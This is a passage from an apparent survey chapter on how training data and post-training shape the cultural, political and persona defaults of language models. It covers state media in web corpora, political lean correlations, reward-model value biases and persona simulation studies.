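Any cultural or value defaults in a base model must come from its training text. A crawler copies web pages, software sorts them by language and discards what looks like junk, and the developers choose how much of each kind of text to use. Each step can change which kinds of people the model treats as likely writers of an unsigned sentence.

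### Languages on the web and in the training mix

Of the websites whose language W3Techs (2026) could identify, 49.7 percent were in English, followed by Spanish at 6.1 percent and German at 6.0 percent. The survey counts every site equally, regardless of size. Most open pretraining datasets draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites Common Crawl statistics that show a similar English share, about half. Common Crawl calls English overrepresented, and since December 2024 it has asked speakers of other languages to submit web addresses.

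Some widely spoken languages barely appear in Common Crawl. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report based on the project's statistics for a 2026 crawl, puts Gujarati at 0.0127 percent of pages. Its roughly 65 million native speakers make up 0.8 percent of humanity, about 60 times its share of pages.

Developers have often increased the share of English further. GPT-3's training data were 93 percent English and 1.8 percent French, the next most common language, according to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025). Sometimes a single filter is responsible. The developers of TxT360, an open pretraining dataset, kept a Common Crawl page only if a language detector classified it as English with a score of at least 0.65, according to their reply to Leon-Leee in *about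 language distribution*. FineWeb, another open dataset, keeps other languages but has much less text in them. Its English part has more than 15 trillion tokens, and a companion dataset for all other languages has about 3 trillion words, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders cannot check the language mix of many well-known models, because firms such as Meta and DeepSeek publish the models' parameters but not the training data.

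A model's defaults in a language probably depend more directly on who publishes in that language than on its share of the corpus. When an English prompt about an ageing mother names no country, the model has to infer who is likely to write such a sentence, and most of its evidence is English text. Adding Vietnamese pages would mainly change its answers in Vietnamese, though some effects may carry over to other languages. The defaults in English therefore depend heavily on which English speakers publish online, while those in a small language depend on the few organizations that publish in it.

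### State media in the training data

Governments publish a great deal of free text. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb for "state media", a category broad enough to include both the BBC and Russia's RT, and found 118 million articles from 136 countries. Such articles made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, but outlets under government editorial control supplied 93 percent of them, up from 39 percent in 2013. Most of the latest rise occurred because independent broadcasters asked crawlers to stay away much more often than controlled outlets did. The 93 percent also includes Voice of America and its sister stations, which the underlying database moved to the controlled category only in 2025. With the database's 2022 labels, the figure is 82 percent.

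State media make up much more of the web in some smaller languages: 17.8 percent of pages in Uyghur, 7.8 percent in Belarusian and 6.8 percent in Khmer. State-controlled outlets supply 85 percent of the Khmer state media text, so a Southeast Asian team that adds Khmer web pages to a foreign base model also adds a good deal of official prose. But a high share doesn't always mean propaganda. In Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7 percent) and Māori (6.8 percent), all of the state media text comes from independent public broadcasters.

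Counting by web address misses most copies of official text, so removing official websites from a corpus would leave most of that text in place. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, another open dataset, for long passages from about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part. Only 12 percent of the matching documents, or about 0.2 percent of all the Chinese documents, came from a known government or news site. Li and colleagues also found that state outlets made up 0.2 percent of Chinese pages, though they used different data and a different definition.

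The matches were concentrated in political writing. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the match rate was 3 to 24 percent. This text is therefore likely to affect what a model writes about the Communist Party much more than what it writes about caring for parents.

Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages. Every version then went through the same kind of English post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered political questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the starting model did in almost 80 percent of comparisons. The other two sets also made the answers more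 favourable, but by less.

This is the best evidence here that pretraining text can set a default, because the researchers varied the text and held everything else constant. They took the final measurements on post-trained models, so the effect also survives ordinary post-training. It may be smaller in commercial models. New text can easily shift a model trained on little text in that language, and these articles came at the end of pretraining, whereas a company would mix them into trillions of other tokens.

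Commercial chat models show a pattern consistent with an effect of state media. On the paper's companion website, Waight and colleagues report that human annotators found the answer in Chinese more favourable to China than the one in English in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, the less free the press was, the more favourably models wrote about the government in its national language. Messing, a member of the team, repeated the country comparison with newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability. But people in countries without a free press may also praise their governments more, or criticize them less, in their own posts. The correlation can't separate this from the effect of state media.

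### Matching political stances to documents

Most training text has no single publisher, so tracing a general political lean takes a different approach. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew large random samples from the training data of three open model families and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 6 percent of the documents in OLMo 3's main dataset leaned left or right. The researchers also classified the documents' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state.

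To measure the models' stances on the same issues, the team gave them 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 combinations of wording and instructions with 30 sampled answers. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the data's stance and the model's stance across the eight issues.

| Model | Training data | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Correlation |
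| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3, base | Dolmino 3 (last stage of pretraining) | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Falcon2, base | RefinedWeb | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, base | The Pile | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| OLMo 3, after supervised fine-tuning | Instruction data | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3, after preference optimization | Preference data | 4.46 | 0.93 |

These correlations are only limited evidence that models' political stances come from their pretraining documents. Each correlation is based on just eight points. The four pretraining datasets also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so OLMo 3's stances would probably correlate with Falcon2's data almost as well as with its own. The base models' stances were also not very clear. OLMo 3 and Falcon2 had no significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four.

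The datasets barely overlap, and different organizations filtered them in different ways, yet all of them lean in the same direction on every issue. On foreign and economic policy, filtering did change how strongly they lean. Dolmino 3, which OLMo's developers filtered more heavily for quality, has nearly the same balance of left and right as Dolma 3. So for English text, ordinary quality filters don't seem to change the overall political direction. They could still affect which countries' writers remain, but this study didn't examine that.

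The developer's location also seems to matter less than the source of the training text. Falcon2 comes from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, but both were trained mostly on English web pages, and their base models lean the same way on most issues. This is one of the few comparisons between developers that uses base models.

OLMo 3's stances kept their direction through post-training and mostly became stronger. This could be because post-training sharpened existing stances, or because the fine-tuning data, which lean further left than the pretraining data, added new influence.

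### Text from chat models

Recent base models may have been pretrained on other models' answers, so describing them as "before post-training" is no longer quite accurate. Milička and colleagues point out that nobody can rule out such data for models such as Llama and Mistral. They treat OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively clean and compare it to steel that has no radioactive contamination because it was made before the first nuclear tests.

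Chatbot answers in the pretraining data blur the earlier split of a model's final lean into a base lean and a change during post-training. If the crawl picked up thousands of ChatGPT answers, part of what looks like the base lean is the result of OpenAI's post-training. Two base models could then resemble each other because their developers unknowingly trained them on the same assistant's answers. Some companies may also train on another model's output deliberately, and Haslett and colleagues note that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of this.

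Chatbots can't have caused the left lean of web text, though they may now add to it. The Pile came out in 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT, and has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of any pretraining dataset in the table. There seems to be no similar check for national or cultural leans, but one could train two small models with the same recipe, one on crawls from before November 2022 and one on crawls from 2026, and compare both with national surveys. Any difference would also reflect changes in who publishes online, so a third model, trained on the newer crawls with suspected chatbot text removed, would help separate those changes from the effect of chatbot text.

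Shared post-training data is easier to document. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the Swiss open model, lists 4.2 million examples for supervised fine-tuning. About 46,000 are in Romansh, a language of the Swiss Alps, and about 299,000 come from WildChat, the collection of conversations with OpenAI's chatbots that Bhatia and colleagues used. Even a project that takes great care over its own languages therefore reuses output from American assistants.

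### "Freedom" and "Love"

English-language base models may share a political leaning and still differ in other values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, starting with reward models. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model on people's preferences, so it could inherit values from the original model.

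The researchers tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They used 27 wordings of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and another 27 that asked for the worst thing. Each model scored one-word answers from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. Some of the words express agency, the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "skills"), and others express communion, or relationships with other people ("love", "friends").

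The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma ones did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing in the world. A model that simply gave high scores to words like "success" in any context would have ranked them higher for both questions. The differences were medium-sized, with Cohen's *d* (the difference in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43.

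Llama reward models favour agency only relative to Gemma reward models. When the researchers scored every token in the shared vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring answers for the Llama models included on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma models. Both families rate love and friendship highly, but Llama models rate freedom and opportunity higher than Gemma models do.

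To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues went back to the language models and ranked 82 nouns from the dictionary by the probability each model gave them as the next word. The same split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, so the difference existed before post-training. The ranking doesn't show how often either base model would actually give such an answer, because a word can rank high among the 82 nouns and still be very unlikely.

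They also looked for the words on which two models differ most, without choosing a list in advance. The idea comes from the objective for preference optimization given earlier. The model that maximizes it is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

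The last term is the same for every response, so the logarithm of the ratio is enough to determine which responses get a higher reward. This works for any two models. If Gemma is the reference and Llama the result, the log-ratio describes the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama, although no such training took place.

Plain log-ratios give too much importance to junk. Suppose Gemma gives some stray symbol a probability of $10^{-12}$ and Llama gives it $10^{-8}$. The log-ratio is 9.2, although neither model would ever write the symbol. A word that goes from 0.1 to 0.5 has a log-ratio of only 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, with $p$ for Gemma and $q$ for Llama:

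$$\mathrm{MWLR}=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

This is the mixture-weighted log-ratio. In the example, the word now scores 0.48 and the symbol scores almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered all ten.

For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, at 0.50, so it most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B. At the other end, "Love" scored −0.39. Only the asterisks that mark bold text scored lower, so the measure picks up formatting habits as well as values. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap mostly grew with size. All of these models were instruction-tuned, so the "Freedom" and "Love" scores include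 the effects of Meta's and Google's post-training. Only the ranking of nouns shows the split in the base models.

### How much preference data removes the difference

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and data for both. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same.

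More data reduced the difference further. The team trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the gap between Llama and Gemma. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and the gap between it and the other two remained after 106,000 pairs. Another team's reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, also still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its leanings too.

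The training objective suggests why the difference lasts. The reward model learns to score the preferred response in each pair above the rejected one:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

This formula doesn't set a score for answers that the pairs don't cover. If annotators mostly compared coding help and summaries, training would do little to change the model's initial ranking of "freedom" and "love". This would fit Bhatia and colleagues' finding that standard preference data seldom contrast values.

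There is less evidence that the difference lasts than that it existed in the first place. The evidence that it lasts comes from one question and small models. Those models were already instruction-tuned at the start, so the results can't show how much of the lasting gap came from pretraining alone. The evidence also concerns reward models, and a chatbot trained with one may not adopt all of its preferences. Ryan and colleagues found that chat models hardly adopted their reward model's ranking of countries.

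Meta's and Google's models differ in whether they value agency or communion. Both developers are American, so this difference doesn't measure national culture, even though agency sounds like individualism and communion like its opposite. A similar gap between an American and a Chinese model therefore doesn't have to come from either country's culture. Qwen's preference for communion also can't be assumed to reflect Chinese culture, because nobody has compared it with the answers of Chinese people.

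### Chinese models and American answers

Haslett and colleagues compared ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, and ten from American companies with people in both countries. The models answered a 36-item questionnaire about moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. The researchers adjusted for some respondents giving higher ratings in general, then measured how similar each model's pattern of answers was to that of each of several thousand Chinese and American respondents.

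Both American and Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by an average of about 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, the model's country of origin made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese made its answers slightly more like those of Chinese people. Much of the survey gap came from questions about homosexuality and casual sex, which Chinese respondents accepted less than Americans did, and corporal punishment, which they accepted more.

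The survey result is firmer than the moral questionnaire result, although the main analysis left out five models that refused some questions. On the moral questionnaire, even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. This may be because the Chinese answers varied more, so any single profile would match them poorly. Each model's tilt towards Americans was clearly larger than that of the Chinese average, so the variation doesn't fully explain the models' tilt.

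All 20 models were post-trained. Haslett and colleagues suggest three causes: the large share of English text online, training on the output of American chatbots, and safety training that teaches models to avoid harm, a value that the American participants also rated highly. The first would make the base models lean towards American answers too. The other two could make a Chinese model lean that way after post-training even if its base model did not.

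Chinese models do stand out when the subject is China's government. In Messing's comparison of nine recent models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* also reports that models' ratings of political figures differ with the developer's region and the language of the prompt, and notes that training data, supported languages and moderation rules are hard to separate as causes. Regulation is an obvious possible cause in China, which requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The models tested had again already been through post-training. A Chinese chatbot can apparently defend the Party and still answer questions about divorce more like an American than like a Chinese person, which would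 make sense if state rules and state text mainly concern politics.

### BLOOM and Qwen

One comparison suggests that a more multilingual corpus makes a model less Western. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) put World Values Survey questions to five models and ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched each model's. They then compared each model's ranking with the countries' rankings on the five WEIRD traits, using Kendall's correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

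| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Educated | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Industrialized | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Rich | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Democratic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

BLOOM, trained on 46 languages, and Qwen, trained mainly on Chinese and English, have the lowest correlations on most traits. Zhou and colleagues attribute BLOOM's result to its multilingual data. But they also found that BLOOM's answers conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights most often, in 15.6 percent of cases, compared with 11.9 percent for GPT-4. Qwen's rate of 14.0 percent nearly matched GPT-3.5's 13.9 percent.

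Near-random answers could also explain BLOOM's scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are post-trained, but the method description gives only family names for the open models, without saying whether they were base or chat versions. The name BLOOM usually refers to a base model. If the researchers used that model, its answers may have been spread almost evenly across the options, and the ranking of countries would then partly reflect how divided each population is. A model that picks answers almost at random will also agree with some sexist statements. It would be expected to have low WEIRD scores and more conflicts with human rights, whether or not it had learned anything from BLOOM's 46 languages. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen, which is a stronger and more recent model, but the version used is equally unclear.

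Neither study establishes whether Chinese or multilingual base models have different defaults from American ones. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 would be good models to test first because their developers have also published the base versions. Researchers could ask the base and finished versions of each model the 19 survey questions in Chinese and English, averaging over answer orders and using a free-text format as a check. If the base models are already closer to Americans, the cause is probably in the pretraining text, including any chatbot answers it contains. If only the finished models are closer, post-training is the more likely cause.

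## How wide a range of people can a base model speak as?

A base model that leans Western by default may still write convincingly as a grandmother in Manila if the prompt shows who is writing. The theory behind this possibility treats the model as a mixture of speakers. It applies the earlier distinction between persona weights and portrayals to anything a model might write, not just stances.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that pretraining pushes a model toward a mixture of personas, where a persona includes the speaker's mood, beliefs and goals. The training loss is lowest when the model's probability for each continuation of a context matches how often people continue it that way, which depends on who they are. Ideal training on a perfectly representative corpus would therefore reproduce the mix of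 personas among humans, but a model trained on a real corpus can at best reproduce the mix among the people who wrote that corpus.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows in a toy experiment that next-token prediction can teach a model to write as different kinds of speaker without any speaker labels. In an invented encyclopedia, a third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each by a single unnamed author. Of the articles it then generated, 31 percent fitted the first kind of author, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set that state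 to its average for the first kind of author, 89 percent of the generated statements were ones that such authors believe. The network could therefore write from a consistent set of beliefs, although its output as a whole was inconsistent. Andreas points out that real models separate their speakers less cleanly.

### How context shifts the weights

Suppose the model knows only two kinds of speaker, A and B, and the prompt $c$ gains a new piece of text $e$. Bayes' rule gives the new ratio of their weights:

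$$\frac{p(B\mid c,e)}{p(A\mid c,e)}=\frac{p(e\mid c,B)}{p(e\mid c,A)}\times\frac{p(B\mid c)}{p(A\mid c)}$$

In the earlier example of the ageing mother, speakers of kind A (weight 0.9) would recommend taking her in with probability 0.3, and speakers of kind B, from the more family-centred community (weight 0.1), with probability 0.9. Suppose the writer adds that all nineteen of them eat at her table on Sundays, and that B is eight times as likely as A to write this. The odds for B rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a weight of 0.47, and the probability that the text recommends taking her in rises from 0.36 to 0.58. A second, equally strong detail raises the weight to 0.88 and the probability to 0.83, even though the prompt never names the community.

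*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar movement inside a language model. As the prompt added more first-person statements by one persona, the model's internal state moved towards the direction associated with that persona. Averaged over three personas, it ended at 0.96 on a scale where 1 would be a complete match. The persona study that this work builds on used an instruction-tuned model, so how closely a base model follows Bayes' rule is less certain. Nobody knows the weights that a real pretrained model starts from, either.

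### Rare personas and badly portrayed ones

A model can fail a community because the persona is rare (has a low weight) or because the portrayal is wrong. The next table adds equally informative details one at a time for three models. The first and third are the models from the earlier example, which differ only in how they portray the community (0.9 versus 0.35). The second portrays it correctly but gives it a weight of 0.001.

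| Telling details in the prompt | Weight 0.1, portrayed well | Weight 0.001, portrayed well | Weight 0.1, portrayed badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

With two details or fewer, a rare persona and a badly portrayed one look the same. With five, the rare persona is almost right, while the badly portrayed one stays wrong however many are added. Rarity is therefore fairly easy to overcome. Even a one-in-a-million speaker becomes more likely than not after seven such details, if each is independent evidence. Correcting a wrong portrayal requires new training data, or at least a prompt that supplies the missing views.

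The two defects are harder to separate in real models, because the model also uses its portrayal of the community to identify the speaker. The factor of eight came from $p(e\mid c,B)$, the probability that a member of the community would write about the Sunday meal. If the model learned about the community from outsiders, it may respond to the food and festivals that outsiders mention and miss what members write about themselves. The weight then stays low even when the text is long and authentic.

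Kang and colleagues note that a label listing a few demographic traits fits a huge number of different people, so two runs from the same label can produce respondents who disagree about everything else. They don't count this as an error, since the model has drawn two members of the same group.

### American economic opinions, before and after post-training

Grief-Albert and colleagues ran the most direct test of persona range on base models. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B and of two sizes of Olmo 3, using the free-text interview format on 59 economic questions that Pew asked Americans in 2019. The prompt named either no group or one of six: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

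They tested whether the simulated groups differed from each other as the real ones do. For each of the 15 pairs of groups, they measured the total variation distance between the two groups' answers, once for the models and once for people. The table shows how well the models' distances correlate with the human ones, and how large they are in comparison.

| Model | Average Wasserstein error in emulation | Correlation of group differences | Size of group differences (human = 1) |
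| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.70 | 0.54 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.57 | 0.35 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.64 | 0.59 | 2.06 |
| Evenly spread answers | 0.58 | – | – |

The base models were closer to people than the post-trained models were in every comparison. They reproduced the pattern of differences between groups, but the differences were about 70 percent as large as those between people, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

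The mixture account offers a simple but incomplete explanation for the shrinkage. If the line "I am a Democrat" moved 70 percent of the weight to Democrats and left 30 percent on the general public, and the model portrayed everyone correctly, all differences between groups would shrink to exactly 70 percent of their true size. But such a model would also match the public almost perfectly when the prompt named no group. The real base models' total variation distance from the American public was 0.24 to 0.25, hardly better than their distance from individual groups (0.22 to 0.30). Most of their error therefore seems to have little to do with which group they were simulating. It may come from the interview format, the judge, or mistaken assumptions about American economic opinion in general.

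The true shrinkage may also be greater than 70 percent. Each simulated group had about 80 usable answers per question, and two batches of 80 answers from the same four-option distribution will typically differ by around 0.1 by chance. Grief-Albert and colleagues don't mention subtracting this difference. Chance can't explain the correlations, but a model would get much of the pattern just by knowing which groups are left and which are right, because four of the six are political.

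A wrong mix of correctly portrayed groups can only shrink the differences between them, so a model that doubles the differences must be portraying the groups themselves incorrectly. For example, if 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another support a policy, and a model gives every member their group's majority view, a difference of 20 points becomes one of 100. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found the same kind of caricature in personality questionnaires, though it tested eight instruction-tuned models and no base models. The models that followed their assigned personas most closely separated those personas by more than six standard deviations, where a difference of two would already count as huge between human groups.

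The base models predicted the opinions of very liberal Americans much better than evenly spread answers would have, but did barely better than that for very conservative Americans. Their average Wasserstein error was 0.47 for both groups, while evenly spread answers would have had an error of 0.77 for the very liberal group and 0.50 for the very conservative one. Because the prompt stated the ideology outright, the weak result for very conservative Americans is more likely due to the models portraying them poorly than to the models giving them a low prior probability.

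Post-trained models retain the information about groups. When the task was to state percentages, the post-trained Qwen3-14B had an error of 0.42 and the post-trained Olmo 3 32B had an error of 0.35, both lower than either base model's error with emulation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.27. A strong post-trained model is therefore the better choice for estimating how opinion splits in a group. Base models are better at writing what individual members might write.

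### Why post-training narrows the range

Post-trained replies were also much more alike. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the share of two-word sequences that two replies to the same question have in common, and found it was 8 to 14 times as high for post-trained models as for base models. They suggest that a post-trained model may simulate an assistant who is simulating a Democrat, for example, so that the same assistant character shapes its portrayal of every group. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training makes all output less varied, whether or not the model is adopting a persona.

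The training objectives give a reason to expect some narrowing. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, point out that pretraining and reinforcement learning penalize omissions very differently. Pretraining minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{human}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$, which becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something people write. The penalty in preference optimization has the model's own distribution first, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If the model drops all text by speakers with a total weight of $w$ and scales up the rest, that penalty is only

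$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log\frac{1}{1-w}$$

The penalty is 0.69 for dropping half of all speakers, 0.11 for dropping a tenth, and 0.01 for dropping one in a hundred. If the reward even slightly favours other answers, dropping the rarest personas incurs the smallest penalty.

SimBench tests the advantage of base models on a much larger scale and seems to confirm it for the questions that divide people most. It combines 20 English-language datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, and scores 45 models by how much closer they come to human answers than an even spread across the answer options would. A perfect match scores 100 and an even spread averages 0. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agree and lowered them where people are most divided. The correlation between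 the benefit of tuning and human disagreement was −0.94.

But the scoring produces much of this pattern by itself. Because the scale uses an average over each dataset, a model that always spreads its answers evenly scores 100 on a question where people split evenly, and loses points where they agree. Base models read through answer letters often give nearly even answers, as the survey studies showed, so they would score well on divided questions without portraying anyone. The best base model in the benchmark, Olmo 2 32B, scored only 15.9 overall, against 40.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks also differed, since Hu and colleagues read letter probabilities from base models but asked tuned models for percentages. SimBench shows that tuned models are good at estimation, but it is much weaker evidence about which models can emulate people.

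### Steering with a label or with earlier answers

Santurkar and colleagues ran an early test of whether a prompt can make a model answer more like a particular group. They chose 500 contentious questions and 22 American groups, and told the models which group to answer for in the three ways described earlier. Most models, both base and post-trained, gave answers somewhat closer to the group's, with the exception of ada, the smallest base model.

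Steering raised the scores of most groups by a similar amount, so a model that fitted some groups better than others by default still did so afterward. If the prompts had shifted probability toward the intended speakers, the groups furthest from the default should have gained the most. The similar gain across groups looks more like an effect of the longer prompt, which may simply help a model predict that an answer letter comes next.

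Even the modest gains are probably overstated. For each question, the researchers kept whichever of the three prompts came closest to the human answers and compared it with a single default prompt. The best of three prompts will usually beat one, even if none of them contains useful information. These base models are also several generations old, and the test used answer letters in a fixed order. The results are better evidence that a label fixes little than that the missing groups were absent from the models.

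A person's earlier answers carry more information than a label. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call the ability to use such evidence "in-context steerability". They distinguish it from the more familiar use of examples to show a model what task to do. In one of their tests, the prompt gives one respondent's answers to up to 21 World Values Survey questions, and the model must predict that person's next answer. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B on this and many similar tasks. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, it raised accuracy more often than it lowered it.

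On the World Values Survey task, Gemma's accuracy fell only slightly after tuning, from 42.1 to 40.4 percent, but the probabilities it gave to answers other than its best guess changed much more. The average loss, $-\log p$ of the respondent's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, meaning that the typical probability of that answer fell from 0.22 to 0.02. The base model was also well calibrated, with probabilities that differed from the actual success rate by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 22 points for the tuned version. Qwen showed nearly the same change and Llama a much smaller one.

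Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create expectations too strong for the context to override. In the mixture account, this would mean that a few speakers start with nearly all the weight. But the result doesn't establish how well the base models adapted to each respondent, because guessing the most common answer to each question would also be right fairly often, and the published figures don't include that baseline.

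Their remedy, also called Spectrum Tuning, shows that a model can learn to follow a task description without losing its range. They trained the base models on many sets of varied answers, such as different people's opinions or random draws from a distribution. Each training example contains a description and a series of answers in random order, and only the answers count towards the training loss. The model therefore does best by initially covering everything the description allows, then narrowing its predictions in proportion to the evidence after each answer. On seven new datasets, the resulting models matched the target distributions better than the base models did in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. They also put over 90 percent of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for the base models. The loss of range therefore comes from the usual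 training data and objectives, and developers can avoid it.

### Life stories

A whole life story might give a base model enough evidence about a speaker when a label does not. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, had base models answer the request "Tell me about yourself" about 10,000 times. One of the narrators is in their sixties, grew up poor in the backwoods, and remembers dinners from a small paper bag. Because a story may not reveal the narrator's age or income, the researchers asked each narrator demographic questions several times. They then matched every real respondent in a Pew survey with a narrator who had similar traits, and the base model answered the survey as a continuation of that narrator's story.

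With Llama 3 70B, this came closer to human answers than short descriptions did on all three surveys they tried, but not by much:

| Pew survey | Short biography | List of traits as questions and answers | Life story | Two random halves of the human sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedical and food issues | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| Political typology | 0.348 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
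| AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.288 | 0.081 |

The figures are average Wasserstein distances, so lower is better. Life stories reduced the error by 3 to 10 percent compared with the better of the two short descriptions. Moon and colleagues report a gain of up to 18 percent in their summary, but that figure matches a different comparison, between well-matched stories and stories assigned to respondents at random. With their other base model, Mixtral 8x22B, these life stories gave a lower error than the short biography on one survey and a higher error on the other two. Each survey contributed only six to eight questions.

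Post-trained models did much worse with the same life stories. On the first survey, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B had an error of 0.413. But the base version of the smaller Llama 3 8B did no better, at 0.416, so a base model also has to be capable enough to use a long story.

On the first survey, the life-story method with Llama 3 70B fit older and non-White Americans less well. Its error was 0.200 for Americans under 50 and 0.303 for those over 65, and 0.233 for White respondents and 0.311 for everyone else. Smaller human samples explain only a little of this. Moon and colleagues attribute the gaps to a shortage of stories from some groups, which forces poorer matches. If so, the problem with age is that the model seldom invents old narrators. But it could equally be that the model gives its old narrators a young person's opinions. One could test this by generating stories until the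 over-65s have as many close matches as the under-50s. If their error stayed high, that would point to the second explanation.

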